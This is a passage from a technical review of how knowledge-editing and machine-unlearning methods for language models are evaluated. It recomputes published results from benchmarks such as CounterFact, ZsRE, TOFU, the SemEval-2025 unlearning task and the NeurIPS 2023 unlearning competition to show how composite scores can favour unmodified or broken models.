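|---|---|---|---|---|
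| Unedited model | 33 | up to 100 | up to 67 | up to 67 |
| New fact stated in the prompt | 78 | 37 | 57 | 67 |
| IKE (adds worked examples to the prompt) | 88 | 38 | 63 | 63 |
| postEdit (the paper's own method) | 96 | 94 | 95 | 98 |

(Own calculations from the published averages; the editing and retention columns are for CounterFact.)

By this average, the unedited model scores higher than both prompting methods on CounterFact. The prompting methods lose most of their retention marks because their replies are shorter. Asked about Marcel Maupi's nationality, ChatGPT originally replied "Marcel Maupi was a French national", and with IKE it replied "Italian". Anybody who wanted the fact changed would prefer the short reply. The harmonic mean wouldn't fully solve this, since it gives 50 to both the unedited model and the plain prompt. The underlying problem is that the editing score includes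 the unrelated questions, which the unedited model answers perfectly. If the editing score covered only the questions whose answers should change, the unedited model would get 0 for editing and a harmonic mean of 0.

Park and colleagues report a "Total Avg" that covers efficacy, generalization, specificity and general ability. Its published values match the average of two other columns (own calculation). One is general ability on five benchmarks, and the other is the mean of nine figures: seven for efficacy in different contexts, one for paraphrases and one for specificity. Specificity therefore makes up one eighteenth of the total.

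| Llama-3-8B | Nine editing figures, average | Specificity | General ability | Total | Harmonic mean of the two averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 11.9 | 48.1 | 49.9 | 30.9 | 19.2 |
| MEMIT | 74.2 | 34.7 | 47.1 | 60.7 | 57.6 |
| EMMET | 81.4 | 14.7 | 7.4 | 44.4 | 13.6 |

(The last column is an own calculation.)

After editing with EMMET, the model solved no coding problems and got 15% on a four-option knowledge test, where guessing would get 25%. Park and colleagues state plainly that EMMET "completely breaks down" on specificity and general ability, but its total score is still 13 points higher than the unedited model's. Keeping specificity at the unedited model's level would have raised EMMET's total by less than two points.

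### Mathematics and code

Tests on neighbouring facts cannot show whether a model still does arithmetic. Kwon and colleagues argue that specificity tests generally miss damage to other abilities because their questions normally come from the same dataset as the edits. They cite earlier studies in which a single round of editing changed less than 1% of a LLaMA model's parameters but reduced its accuracy on other tasks to near zero. They also cite earlier findings that edits to programming models cut the share of syntactically valid code by up to 86 percentage points.

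Their own results show the blind spot. They used MEMIT in its usual configuration to edit OLMo-2, an open 7-billion-parameter model. When they increased the number of edits from 1,000 to 3,000, specificity fell from 52% to 44%, while accuracy on school mathematics fell from 64% to 13%.

They therefore add a preservation score, the harmonic mean of accuracy on the six benchmarks mentioned earlier. They argue that a model that has lost one core ability is not "mostly preserved", even if it keeps the other five. After 5,000 edits, the OLMo-2 model solved no coding problems and under 1% of the mathematics problems. Its harmonic mean is 0, while its arithmetic mean is 0.34, about half the unedited model's 0.65 (own calculations). The argument is convincing for a general-purpose model, but weaker for one that will only answer factual questions.

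Kwon and colleagues don't apply the argument consistently. To choose a setting for their method, they add the preservation score to a separate editing score, so a high score on one can make up for a low score on the other. The best setting totals 1.093 and the worst 1.006. The preservation scores in that comparison go up to 0.94, but the unedited model's raw accuracies have a harmonic mean of only 0.61, so the scores must be relative, presumably to the unedited model. If so, the unedited model would score 1.00 for preservation and at least 1.00 in total without learning any new facts (own calculation), which is nearly level with the worst setting.

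### Three faults in testing against fixed answers

The most thorough criticism of preservation tests in model editing comes from Liu and colleagues in January 2026. The usual tests compare the edited model's answers with an answer key. Liu and colleagues argue that preservation means the model behaves as it did before the edit, and that the key is a poor record of its earlier behavior. They describe three faults.

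A model's answers often disagree with the answer key even before any edit. Liu and colleagues put 2,000 of ZsRE's specificity questions to an unedited Llama-3-8B and had a small GPT-5 model judge whether the replies agreed with the key. Only 33% did. On Multi-CounterFact (MCF), a version of CounterFact for large numbers of edits, 51% did. Even the ZsRE replies that agreed with the key matched its wording exactly only 0.5% of the time, so the test marks correct answers such as "MIT" wrong.

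Fluency also raises scores that should depend on knowledge. Under teacher forcing, the unedited model got 40.6% of the answer tokens right on ZsRE questions where it agreed with the answer key, and 37.6% where it didn't. With scores this close, the test can hardly detect that an edit has erased a fact. Comparing old and new answers on MCF separates the two cases better, with 97.6% against 81.2%, but the model still scores 81.2% on facts it didn't give correctly.

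Their third complaint is that each question is scored pass or fail, although behaviour changes by degrees. A neighbouring fact passes as long as the true answer remains more likely than the new one, however much its probability has fallen. This is a weakness, but I think it comes from where the test sets the threshold rather than from pass-or-fail scoring itself. One of the replacements that Liu and colleagues propose also scores each question pass or fail, and it was among the most sensitive.

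### Comparing the model before and after the edit

The alternative is to run the same unrelated questions through the model before and after editing and measure how far its predictions moved. Nobody needs an answer key for this, and the unmodified model scores perfectly by definition. *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (2023), which introduced the benchmark CounterFact+, had already proposed it for neighbouring facts. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If p(w) is the probability of token w coming next before the edit and p*(w) the probability afterwards, the divergence is

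Σ p(w) · log( p(w) / p*(w) )

summed over all tokens. It is 0 if nothing changed and has no upper limit.

Suppose a model completes a sentence about a neighbour with the true answer at probability 0.7, some third answer at 0.2 and the newly inserted answer at 0.1. After the edit, the probabilities are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The model now gives a wrong answer, but this still counts as a pass in the neighbourhood score because the true answer is more likely than the inserted one. The KL divergence between the distributions before and after the edit is 0.63. If the probabilities had moved only to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, it would have been 0.03.

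Liu and colleagues use KL divergence as a baseline and add top-k overlap, which is easier to interpret. It is the share of the model's k most likely next tokens that are still among the k most likely after the edit. With k = 1, it shows whether the top token is the same, and with k = 10, small changes in ranking have little or no effect. Both measures use only the model's predictions for the first token after the question, so the input never includes part of the answer.

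A harder prompt also makes the neighbourhood test more sensitive. *Propagating Knowledge Updates to LMs Through Distillation* (2023) puts the edited statement before the prompt, as in "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The Louvre is in". A model that has learned to say Rome whenever the Eiffel Tower comes up is more likely to get this wrong than "The Louvre is in" alone.

### How the measures respond to more or less damage

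To test which measures detect damage, Liu and colleagues varied λ, a setting in MEMIT. It controls how strongly the method penalizes changes to the model's internal response to a large sample of other facts. They made 2,000 edits at once at each of five values of λ, from 1,500,000 down to 150; the usual value is 15,000. The changes to the internal response grew steadily as the penalty weakened.

| Penalty λ | ZsRE: answer tokens correct | ZsRE: same top token | MCF: true answer likelier | MCF: same top token |
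|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 38.5 | 100 | 89.3 | 100 |
| 1,500,000 | 39.4 | 82.6 | 89.7 | 95.4 |
| 150,000 | 42.2 | 56.0 | 89.2 | 86.5 |
| 15,000 (usual) | 43.4 | 43.6 | 87.7 | 76.8 |
| 1,500 | 43.1 | 38.4 | 87.2 | 74.3 |
| 150 | 42.9 | 29.4 | 87.1 | 74.1 |

(All figures are percentages for Llama-3-8B.)

On ZsRE, the unedited model has the lowest standard specificity score. Liu and colleagues report each score's rank correlation with the disturbance, 1.00 for top-token overlap and 0.60 for the standard ZsRE score, but omit the signs. The 0.60 is in the wrong direction, since the score mostly rose as the disturbance grew (own calculation). This is probably because 2,000 edits in question-and-answer form teach the model to reply in the short style of the answer key.

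For another model, Qwen2.5-7B, editing at λ = 1,500 left the top token unchanged on only 5.6% of the ZsRE questions. Its standard score was still 39.1%, slightly above the unedited model's 38.6%.

The CounterFact comparison is a crude test of preservation, but it works better than the paper's summary suggests. On Llama-3 it moved by less than three points over the whole range, but in the right direction and almost in perfect order, with a correlation of 0.87. It fell by 17 points on Qwen and by nine on GPT-2 XL. The ZsRE score is close to useless as a test of preservation.

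### Ten editing methods with two preservation measures

Liu and colleagues then ran ten editing methods on Llama-3-8B. We can calculate two composite scores for each method from their results. Both are harmonic means of efficacy, success on rephrased questions and a measure of preservation. The "usual" composite measures preservation with the standard specificity score for each dataset, while the "overlap" composite uses the share of unrelated questions on which the top token stayed the same.

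| Method | ZsRE, usual | ZsRE, overlap | MCF, usual | MCF, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 38.1 | 47.7 | 12.6 | 12.7 |
| WISE | 5.5 | 5.5 | 19.7 | 19.9 |
| RLedit | 53.8 | 4.7 | 52.6 | 7.0 |
| RECT | 66.1 | 68.6 | 87.4 | 83.4 |
| MEMIT | 66.3 | 68.4 | 87.9 | 83.9 |
| PRUNE | 66.3 | 68.5 | 87.9 | 83.9 |
| NAMET | 66.7 | 67.0 | 88.0 | 84.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 67.3 | 56.4 | 86.0 | 80.1 |
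| EMMET | 67.3 | 67.3 | 92.0 | 86.7 |
| AdaEdit | 70.3 | 31.8 | 91.2 | 81.0 |
| PMET | 70.3 | 30.6 | 91.4 | 80.5 |

(Own calculations from the published results.)

RLedit is the method in this table that broke the model, as its ZsRE results already showed. On MCF, the top token stayed the same on only 2.57% of unrelated questions, yet the usual composite, 52.6, is 40 points above the unedited model's. The three scores behind it are 57.8, 51.5 and 49.2, all close to what a model would get if it ignored the question when choosing between two answers. The composite is also close to the 51 calculated above for such a model.

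This is probably unfair to RLedit. The title of the paper that introduced it describes "lifelong" editing, in which edits arrive one after another, but Liu and colleagues applied all 2,000 in one batch so that every method faced the same conditions. We therefore can't infer much from the result about how well RLedit works when used as intended. It is still good evidence that the composite can give a respectable score to a model that has stopped working.

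PMET and MEMIT both work, and which scores higher depends on how preservation is measured. With the usual measure, PMET leads on MCF by 91.4 to 87.9, because it does much better on rephrased questions (92.3% against 80.3%) and only a little worse on neighbouring facts (83.9% against 87.7%). With top-token overlap, MEMIT leads by 83.9 to 80.5, since its overlap is 76.8% and PMET's is 61.2%.

On ZsRE the reversal is much larger. PMET and AdaEdit tie for first on the usual composite but fall below the unedited model on the overlap composite. Part of that drop must be harmless, because PMET raised the share of exact matches to the key on unrelated questions from 0.2% to 9.9%, so some of the changed top tokens belong to replies that became shorter and closer to the key. But MEMIT still leads by 83 to 66 on the looser top-10 overlap (own calculation), so a change of style at the first word probably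 doesn't explain the whole drop.

Liu and colleagues single out AlphaEdit as an example. It is designed to confine its changes to directions that don't affect other knowledge. On the standard measures it scores about the same as MEMIT, half a point lower on MCF and two points higher on ZsRE. But its KL divergence is about one and a half times MEMIT's on both datasets, so the protection is incomplete in a way the standard measures don't show.

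They also compare how consistently each measure ranks the methods across the two datasets, since a method that does little damage on one should usually do little on the other. The rank correlation averages 0.82 for the before-and-after measures and 0.10 for the standard ones. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because MEMIT, NAMET, PRUNE and RECT are within 0.2 points of each other on the standard MCF measure, so chance decides their order. One of the two standard correlations also compares different tests, because MCF uses the likelier-answer comparison and ZsRE uses teacher-forced tokens.

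### What the before-and-after measures leave out

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the first token after a question can't represent a whole reply. A model might begin as before and go wrong in the next sentence, or begin differently and say the same thing. They also acknowledge that the strength of the penalty in MEMIT doesn't fully determine how much knowledge survives, although they judge the other measures against it. Their experiments cover only edits made in one large batch, on older models of up to 8 billion parameters. They chose older models because newer ones may have seen the test questions during training.

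The yardstick worries me most. The penalty limits how far the model's internal responses move, and KL divergence and overlap measure how far its outputs move, so I would expect them to rise and fall together. The experiment therefore shows that the new measures are sensitive to change, which the old ones often aren't, but it can't show that the changes they detect would matter to a user. To check that directly, one could collect full replies before and after the edit and have a judge decide whether they mean the same thing. Liu and colleagues already used a language model to compare replies with the answer key, so the extra work would be small. Until somebody does this, it is best to treat a low overlap as a reason to look at the replies.

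Some papers have started to use the new measures. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) reports KL divergence and top-1, top-5 and top-10 overlap alongside standard specificity on both CounterFact and ZsRE. *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (2026) scores the model's generated answers by exact match and by word overlap with the expected answer. This avoids teacher forcing, but it still relies on an expected answer, so "MIT" would still fail the exact match. The older practice also continues. *MuEdit* (November 2026) scores unrelated ZsRE facts by whether the top answer matches the expected one.

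## Scoring an unlearned model: forgetting, remaining ability and one contest's ranking

A tester can check an edited fact by looking for the right answer, such as the new employer, but a forgotten fact has no right answer to look for. Asked about an author it should have forgotten, a model may make a plausible guess, decline to answer or write nonsense, and all three get full marks on a test that only checks whether the old answer is gone. TOFU deals with this by comparing the model with one that was never trained on the author. WMDP, a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, only counts right answers. SemEval-2025 Task 4, an unlearning contest, combined fourteen measures into one score, and its published results are detailed enough for anyone to recompute the ranking.

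### TOFU's forget quality and model utility

TOFU calculates a truth ratio for every question about an author the model was meant to forget. This is the average probability the model gives to several wrong answers, divided by the probability it gives to a reworded correct answer, with both adjusted for length. The ratio is low if the model retains what it learned about the author and near 1 if it doesn't, because the wrong answers are then about as likely as the correct one.

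The testers then compare the ratios from the unlearned model with those from the never-trained model, using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. For example, if 70% of one model's ratios and 50% of the other's are below 0.8, the gap at 0.8 is 0.20. Forget quality is the test's p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the one found if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. A value near 1 means that the test detects no difference between the models, while a value near 0 means that they differ, whether the unlearned model has forgotten too little or too much.

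Penalizing too much forgetting is an advantage over simpler tests. But a p-value depends on the number of questions as well as the size of the difference, and the number of questions varies widely across TOFU's tasks.

| Authors to forget | Questions | Gap that gives p = 0.05 | Forget quality of the unmodified model | Methods with p above 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 400 | 0.10 | 2 × 10⁻²¹ | 2 of 8 |
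| 5% | 200 | 0.14 | 7 × 10⁻¹³ | 7 of 8 |
| 1% | 40 | 0.30 | 0.001 | 8 of 8 |

(Own calculations; the last two columns use the results of Koh and colleagues for Llama-3.2-1B.)

Koh and colleagues treat a p-value above 0.05 as a sign of successful forgetting, and every method meets that standard when the task is to forget 1% of the authors. They attribute this to the task being easier, which is probably part of the reason. The test is also much weaker in this case, since it can miss a difference three times as large.

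On the 1% task, a method called TNPO has an excellent forget quality of 0.77, but by another measure it removed nothing. Koh and colleagues measured the probability that each model gives to the words that carry the answer, such as "Optometrist" in an answer about the job of Carmen Montenegro's father. In the forgotten answers, the average probability of such words was 0.95 before unlearning with TNPO and 0.97 afterward, compared with 0.40 in the never-trained model.

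TOFU's other measure, model utility, is the harmonic mean of nine scores. These come from applying three measures to questions about the other invented authors, real authors and world facts. The three measures are the probability of the correct answer, word overlap with it, and the truth ratio, reversed so that higher is better. Partial damage can be hard to see in the combined score. If a model scores 0.8 on all nine and unlearning halves the three scores for the other invented authors, the knowledge most at risk, utility falls by only a quarter, from 0.80 to 0.60 (own calculation).

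### Choosing settings with a product of losses

Koh and colleagues chose each method's settings using the product of losses discussed earlier, in which the forgetting loss is the negative logarithm of forget quality. The unmodified model gets a perfect 0.000 on this product. They report that score for reference and don't rank the unmodified model against the methods.

The flaw still affected the results, because the search could choose settings that had almost no effect. This explains why SCN, the method mentioned earlier, had the best product in a 1% comparison but the same forgetting loss as the unmodified model. On Llama-2-7B, the search picked a forgetting weight of 0.01 for SCN, compared with 0.20 and 0.40 for the same task on two smaller models. A separate test of privacy leakage gave −100, the value for no forgetting at all.

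When utility rises and the product turns negative, a method scores better if it forgets less, because a larger forgetting loss makes the product lower, and lower counts as better. On Llama-2-7B, the method SCE has the best average product of the eight methods, −1.23, but the worst average forgetting loss, 6.26. Koh and colleagues noticed the most extreme case and warned readers that the low product came from a rise in utility.

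Their gates don't fully prevent this. One of SCE's published results has a forgetting loss of 12.9, above the limit of 12. The utility gate appears to be misprinted. As written, it discards models that lost less than 50% of their utility, which would remove every method in the table.

### WMDP and RWKU

WMDP has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. A model should get fewer of them right after unlearning, ideally only as many as it would by guessing. Researchers usually report accuracy on each subject next to accuracy on MMLU, a general test covering 57 subjects. Guessing would score about 25% on either test. RWKU, which tests whether models can forget 200 famous people, also reports forgetting, knowledge of related subjects and general ability in separate columns.

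Separate columns show both kinds of failure but make methods harder to compare. Koh and colleagues solved this by tuning every method until MMLU accuracy was about 35% and then comparing accuracy on WMDP. That is a fair way to rank methods without a composite, though the level they chose is low. The unmodified model scored 45% on MMLU, so every method had removed about half of its above-chance score. Their own method removed 59% of the above-chance score on biosecurity, 56% on cybersecurity and 49% on MMLU (own calculations), so it damaged dangerous knowledge only slightly more than general knowledge.

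### The SemEval-2025 contest

In *SemEval-2025 Task 4*, Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues (2025) describe a contest they organized, which drew more than 100 submissions from 24 teams. The organizers trained two versions of the open model OLMo, with 7 billion and 1 billion parameters, to memorize 1,387 short documents. These were invented stories, invented biographies with details such as phone numbers and home addresses, and real biographies from Wikipedia. About half formed the forget set, and the rest formed the retain set.

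Teams developed their methods on public data and submitted code, which the organizers ran on private data. This prevented anyone from simply training a fresh model on the retain set. The final score is the arithmetic mean of three parts:

- The task aggregate measures what the model remembers of the documents. For each of the three types of document, the organizers asked the model to continue a text and to answer questions about it. They scored the continuations by word overlap and the answers by exact match, on the forget set and the retain set separately. That makes twelve scores. They subtracted the forget-set scores from 1, so that higher is always better, and took the harmonic mean of all twelve.
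- The membership inference score measures whether an outsider could tell that the model had trained on the forgotten documents.
- MMLU accuracy measures general ability.

The task aggregate is a harmonic mean of twelve scores, so it can hide low ones. The winning team, AILS-NTUA, had an aggregate of 0.827, but its model reproduced the retained stories with an overlap of only 0.49 and the retained Wikipedia texts with 0.56. Its six forget-set scores were all above 0.95. The harmonic mean is 0.97 for the forget-set scores and 0.72 for the six retain-set scores (own calculation).

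General ability is also a poor measure of how well a model remembers the retained documents. The fourth-placed team's model scored 0.485 on MMLU, close to the original model's 0.494, but answered only 17% of the questions about the invented people it should have remembered.

### How membership inference works

A language model usually gives a higher probability to a text it has trained on than to a similar text it hasn't. A membership inference attack uses this difference to guess whether a text was in the training data. The organizers applied it to Wikipedia biographies from the forget set (members) and to similar biographies that the model had not trained on (non-members).

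The result is an AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen member looks more familiar to the model than a randomly chosen non-member. An AUC of 1 means that every forgotten text still stands out as familiar. At 0.5, the attacker can do no better than toss a coin. An AUC near 0 is also a failure, because the forgotten texts are now so improbable that an attacker could recognize them by that. The contest score is therefore

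1 − 2 × |AUC − 0.5|

which is 1 when the AUC is 0.5 and 0 at either extreme.

This makes sense as a goal, but the score changes abruptly with the amount of training. The winning team split the forget set into small portions and trained on each in turn (Premptis, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2025, *AILS-NTUA at SemEval-2025 Task 4*). The AUC was 0.94 with four passes over each portion and 0.29 with seven.

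| Passes | Task aggregate | Membership score | MMLU | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.83 | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| 7 | 0.94 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.65 |

(Averages of three local runs each.)

The membership score accounts for most of the differences in the last column. Going from four passes to five raised one score from close to the official second-place score to above the official winner's.

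The formula also hides which way a method failed. The second-placed team, ZJUKLAB, had a membership score of 0.048, which corresponds to an AUC of either 0.976 or 0.024. Publishing the AUC would have shown which it was. Forgetting too much is at least as likely an explanation as the one Ramakrishna and colleagues gave, which was that the model hadn't fully lost the information. In the team's own tests, one of the two models it merged into its system had an AUC of 0.022 because it had forgotten too much.

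### The excluded entry with the highest score

The team SHA256 scored 0.711 on the 7B model, more than the winner's 0.706. It isn't on the leaderboard because its model scored 0.275 on MMLU, and the organizers required a score above 0.371, 75% of the original model's. In *SHA256 at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, Agrawal and Huang (2025) report a 46% fall from 0.509, their figure for the model before unlearning. After subtracting the 0.25 expected from random guessing from both scores, the fall is about 90% (own calculation).

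The final score did not reflect this damage because MMLU accuracy can hardly change it. If a model loses everything that MMLU measures, its accuracy falls from 0.494 to 0.25, which lowers the final score by a third of that difference, or about 0.08. An AUC that drifts from 0.50 to 0.62 lowers the score by the same amount.

Gradient ascent, the baseline that reverses training on the forget set, is an even clearer case. It broke the 7B model, leaving a task aggregate of 0 and an MMLU score of 0.269, barely above guessing. But the membership score was 0.912, presumably because a broken model assigns equally low probabilities to seen and unseen texts. The final score was 0.394, higher than the 0.376 that earned fourth place, so without the gate the organizers' example of a failed method would have finished above most of the field.

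The organizers published no score for the unmodified model, but *Atyaephyra at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (Bronec and Helcl, 2025) reports one from local tests. The model scored 0 on the task aggregate, 0 on membership inference and 0.510 on MMLU, for an average of 0.170. Negative preference optimization (NPO), another of the organizers' baselines and a gentler alternative to gradient ascent, scored 0.188, only slightly more than the unmodified model.

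The next table recomputes the results in three ways. The first takes the harmonic mean of the three parts. The other two rescale MMLU so that guessing scores 0 and the original model's 0.494 scores 1, then one takes the arithmetic mean and the other the harmonic mean.

| 7B entry | Task aggregate | Membership score | MMLU | Contest formula | Harmonic mean | Arithmetic, MMLU rescaled | Harmonic, MMLU rescaled |
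|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHA256 (excluded) | 0.964 | 0.894 | 0.275 | 0.711 | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| AILS-NTUA (1st) | 0.827 | 0.847 | 0.443 | 0.706 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| ZJUKLAB (2nd) | 0.944 | 0.048 | 0.471 | 0.487 | 0.12 | 0.63 | 0.13 |
| YNU (3rd) | 0.834 | 0.139 | 0.436 | 0.470 | 0.28 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Gradient ascent (baseline) | 0 | 0.912 | 0.269 | 0.394 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Mr. Snuffleupagus (4th) | 0.387 | 0.256 | 0.485 | 0.376 | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
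| iShumei-Chinchunmei (5th) | 0.496 | 0 | 0.481 | 0.326 | 0 | 0.48 | 0 |
| Unmodified model | 0 | 0 | 0.494 | 0.165 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |

(The last three columns and the unmodified model's contest score are own calculations. The two zeros for the unmodified model come from the local tests of Bronec and Helcl.)

Either change alone puts AILS-NTUA clearly ahead of SHA256, without a gate. However, rescaling MMLU while keeping the arithmetic mean doubles the unmodified model's score to 0.33, the same as the wrecked model's. With the harmonic mean, both score 0.

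Below first place, the order depends on the formula. Under the harmonic mean, ZJUKLAB drops from second to fourth of the five ranked teams, and Mr. Snuffleupagus rises from fourth to second, passing YNU. That is hard to call an improvement, because Mr. Snuffleupagus's model had lost much of the retained material, while YNU's had kept most of it and forgotten what it should. Their order reverses because of the membership score, the least stable of the three parts. A stricter average makes a composite depend more on its lowest-scoring component, which helps only if that component is reliable.

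### Differences between runs

Bronec and Helcl repeated their experiments with five random seeds, which shows how much a score depends on chance. After ten passes over the data, their best settings had an average final score of 0.516, with a standard deviation of 0.089. Nearly all of the variation came from the membership score, which had a standard deviation of 0.269, compared with 0.020 for the task aggregate and 0.010 for MMLU.

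The gap between SHA256 and AILS-NTUA was 0.005, and that between second and third place was 0.017. If other methods vary even a quarter as much, neither gap shows which method is better. The winner's lead of 0.22 over second place is much less likely to be due to such variation. The organizers also let each team submit up to five versions of its code and counted the best eligible result, which favours teams whose scores vary widely.

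A programming error had a larger effect than most of the methods did. It stopped Bronec and Helcl's submission after three passes on the 7B model instead of twenty, and the submission finished outside the top five. They corrected the error in time for the 1B model and came third there.

### What the gate let through

A model could lose half of its measured ability and still pass the gate of 0.371 (own calculation). The gate requires 75% of the original MMLU score, but guessing alone earns 0.25. The original model scored 0.244 above chance, and a model at the gate scores 0.121 above it. To preserve 75% of the ability above chance, the gate would have to be 0.433. All five leading teams would have passed that too, with scores between 0.436 and 0.485.

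Most entries on the 7B model cleared the gate, though it excluded the gradient-ascent baseline and a few teams besides SHA256. Ramakrishna and colleagues suspect that teams deliberately stopped unlearning before MMLU fell too far. If so, the gate worked as intended, at least for the ability it measured.

The 1B track had no gate, because the original model was already close to guessing on MMLU. SHA256 came second there with 0.652. Agrawal and Huang say their model kept 88% of its original MMLU accuracy, but that accuracy was 0.243, slightly worse than guessing. The other four models in the top five scored between 0.242 and 0.250. So MMLU added about 0.08 to each final score and did not show which teams had damaged the model. The organizers needed a test easy enough for the original 1B model to pass.

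Without a gate, a run can score higher than another despite a lower MMLU. In *iShumei-Chinchunmei at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, the fifth-placed team, Sun and Li (2025), tried many combinations of techniques on the 1B model. The runs with the highest final scores, up to 0.550, trained only on the forget set and reduced MMLU to 0.229. The team rejected these runs by hand and preferred one that scored 0.421 with an MMLU of 0.275.

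Sun and Li's published scores probably contain a mistake. In the runs that barely altered the 7B model, the column labelled as the task aggregate is exactly a third of MMLU, which is what the contest's final score would be for those runs. They seem to have averaged that final score with two of its own components. Without the extra averaging, the discarded run still leads, by 0.424 to 0.395 (own calculation).

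Many of Sun and Li's damaged runs scored exactly 0.229 or 0.269 on MMLU, on both model sizes, and the gradient-ascent baseline also scored 0.269. This is probably because these models choose the same letter for every question, and the correct answers aren't spread quite evenly over the four letters. A published accuracy that matches one of these values is a reason to read the model's answers.

### "6 6 6" and "10 10 10"

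A model can pass the contest's MMLU threshold comfortably and still be unable to hold a conversation. ZJUKLAB's system combined a model that had forgotten too much with one that had forgotten too little. In *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) report that the system scored 0.806 in local tests, well above the winner's official score, with an MMLU of 0.480 and a nearly perfect membership score. In the official run it scored 0.487. They suggest that the membership score fell because the public and private data differed.

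The same paper reports that the model answered "6 6 6 6", and continued in the same way, when asked which city the Eiffel Tower is in. It gave the same reply when asked for the email address of an invented person in the forget set, and the contest counts that reply as successful forgetting. Xu and colleagues then wrote 50 common-knowledge questions, such as what the capital of France is, and the model's score on them fell from 0.88 before unlearning to 0.35 afterwards.

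They modelled these questions on the ones in the forget set, so the test probably overstates the damage to other kinds of question. Even so, the fall is far too large to be chance on 50 questions. Xu and colleagues think the model learned to repeat a digit as a shortcut, because many of the texts it had to forget contain long numbers and repeating a digit is an easy way to avoid the right answer. MMLU missed this because a multiple-choice test only requires the model to prefer one letter to the others, not to write a sentence.

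The winner had a milder form of the problem. Premptis and colleagues say their model often gave repetitive answers to general queries, usually repeating the number 10. In one example, it continued a retained story correctly for two sentences and then wrote "the empowering power of love and 10 10 10 10".

The forget-set scores could have served as a warning. Premptis and colleagues approximated a never-trained model by training the original OLMo on the retain set alone. When it continued the invented biographies from the forget set, its text still had an overlap of 0.59 with the originals, because all the biographies follow the same pattern and differ only in names and numbers. That is a forgetting score of 0.41 on the contest's scale, where the winning entry scored 0.986. A model can hardly avoid the common pattern that completely while writing normal sentences, but the formula gives a higher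 score for avoiding it.

Premptis and colleagues also trained a version that updated the model after every example instead of after every eight. It wrote fluently in nearly all the cases where the submitted version had broken down, and its MMLU score rose to 0.519. They didn't submit it because training took too long, but it would have ranked lower under the contest formula anyway. Its local score was 0.69 (own calculation), compared with an average of 0.75 for the submitted settings. The whole difference came from the membership score, which was 0.67 instead of 0.95.

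## Comparing an unlearned model with one never trained on the data

The SemEval contest gave its winner extra credit for reproducing less of the forgotten biographies than a model never trained on them would. If the aim is to match such a model, forgetting that much is a fault, because even without that training a model gets some answers right.

### Why maximal forgetting is the wrong target

*Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) reports on an unlearning contest run for the 2023 NeurIPS conference. Contestants started from a model that sorts photographs of faces into ten age groups and had to remove the influence of some people's photos. The organizers also retrained models without those photos, and these models still put 85.6% of the removed photos in the right age group, presumably because people of the same age look alike and most of the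 photos came from the most common age group. The retrained models set the ideal result, so a method that cut this accuracy to zero would miss it by about 86 percentage points.

A model that always gets a forgotten item wrong is either broken or avoiding the right answer. Either way, it behaves differently from a model never trained on the item, and an outsider can notice the difference. Triantafillou and colleagues cite earlier work that calls this the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to hide something draws attention to it.

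The earlier sections tested composites on an unmodified model and a wrecked one. Unlearning needs a third check, that no method outscores the never-trained model. A score in *Learning What to Forget* (2026) passes the first two checks but fails this one. It is the fractional drop in a judge's marks on the forget set minus the fractional drop on the retain set. An unmodified model scores 0 − 0 = 0, and a wrecked model scores 1 − 1 = 0. But suppose a never-trained model still gets 30% of the original marks on the forget set by guessing, and all of them on the retain set. It scores 0.70, while a method that gets no marks on the forget set and loses 20% of the marks on the retain set scores 0.80 (own calculation).

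Some developers want less recall than a never-trained model would have, for instance when the forget set describes how to make a weapon. Triantafillou and colleagues mention work that aims for the lowest possible accuracy on the forget set, regardless of what retraining would give. *Position* (2026) argues that researchers overuse the term "machine unlearning", and that anyone who claims it should compare the result with a reference model that represents training without the data. Controlling what a model outputs is a separate goal. A score that always rewards less recall can suit a developer who only wants to suppress answers, but it can't support a claim that the data's influence is gone.

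### The NeurIPS competition's formula

The contest drew 1,121 teams and ranked them by a product of three factors:

score = F × (retain accuracy, unlearned / retrained) × (test accuracy, unlearned / retrained)

F measures forgetting quality. Training with a different random seed gives a slightly different model, so the organizers ran each submission 512 times and compared the results with 512 retrained models. For every photo in the forget set, they recorded each model's confidence in the right age group. They then searched for the cut-off values that best separated the unlearned models from the retrained ones, and turned the error rates of the best test into a number ε:

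ε = max( log((1 − δ − FPR) / FNR), log((1 − δ − FNR) / FPR) )

FPR and FNR are the rates at which a test mistakes one kind of model for the other, in each direction, and δ is a small constant. If δ is close to zero, a test that is wrong 30% of the time in each direction gives ε = 0.85, and one that is wrong 10% of the time gives ε = 2.20. The points a photo earns halve with every step of 0.5 in ε, so a photo with ε = 2.20 earns an eighth as many as one with ε = 0.85 (own calculations). F is the average of these points over all photos.

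This formula does well on all three checks. No test can separate retrained models from other retrained models, so the ideal result gets the highest F and ratios of 1. An unmodified model keeps its accuracy but has a low F, and a wrecked model scores poorly on every factor. The formula doesn't cap the accuracy ratios, so a model that happens to be more accurate than the retrained ones scores slightly higher.

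Better forgetting can still offset a large loss of accuracy in the score. Lowering ε by 0.5 on every photo doubles F, enough to offset a 29% fall in each accuracy (own calculation). The entry with the best forgetting quality, called Sebastian, reset 99% of the weights in most of the network's layers before retraining them, and the accuracy factors reduced its score more than any other entry's.

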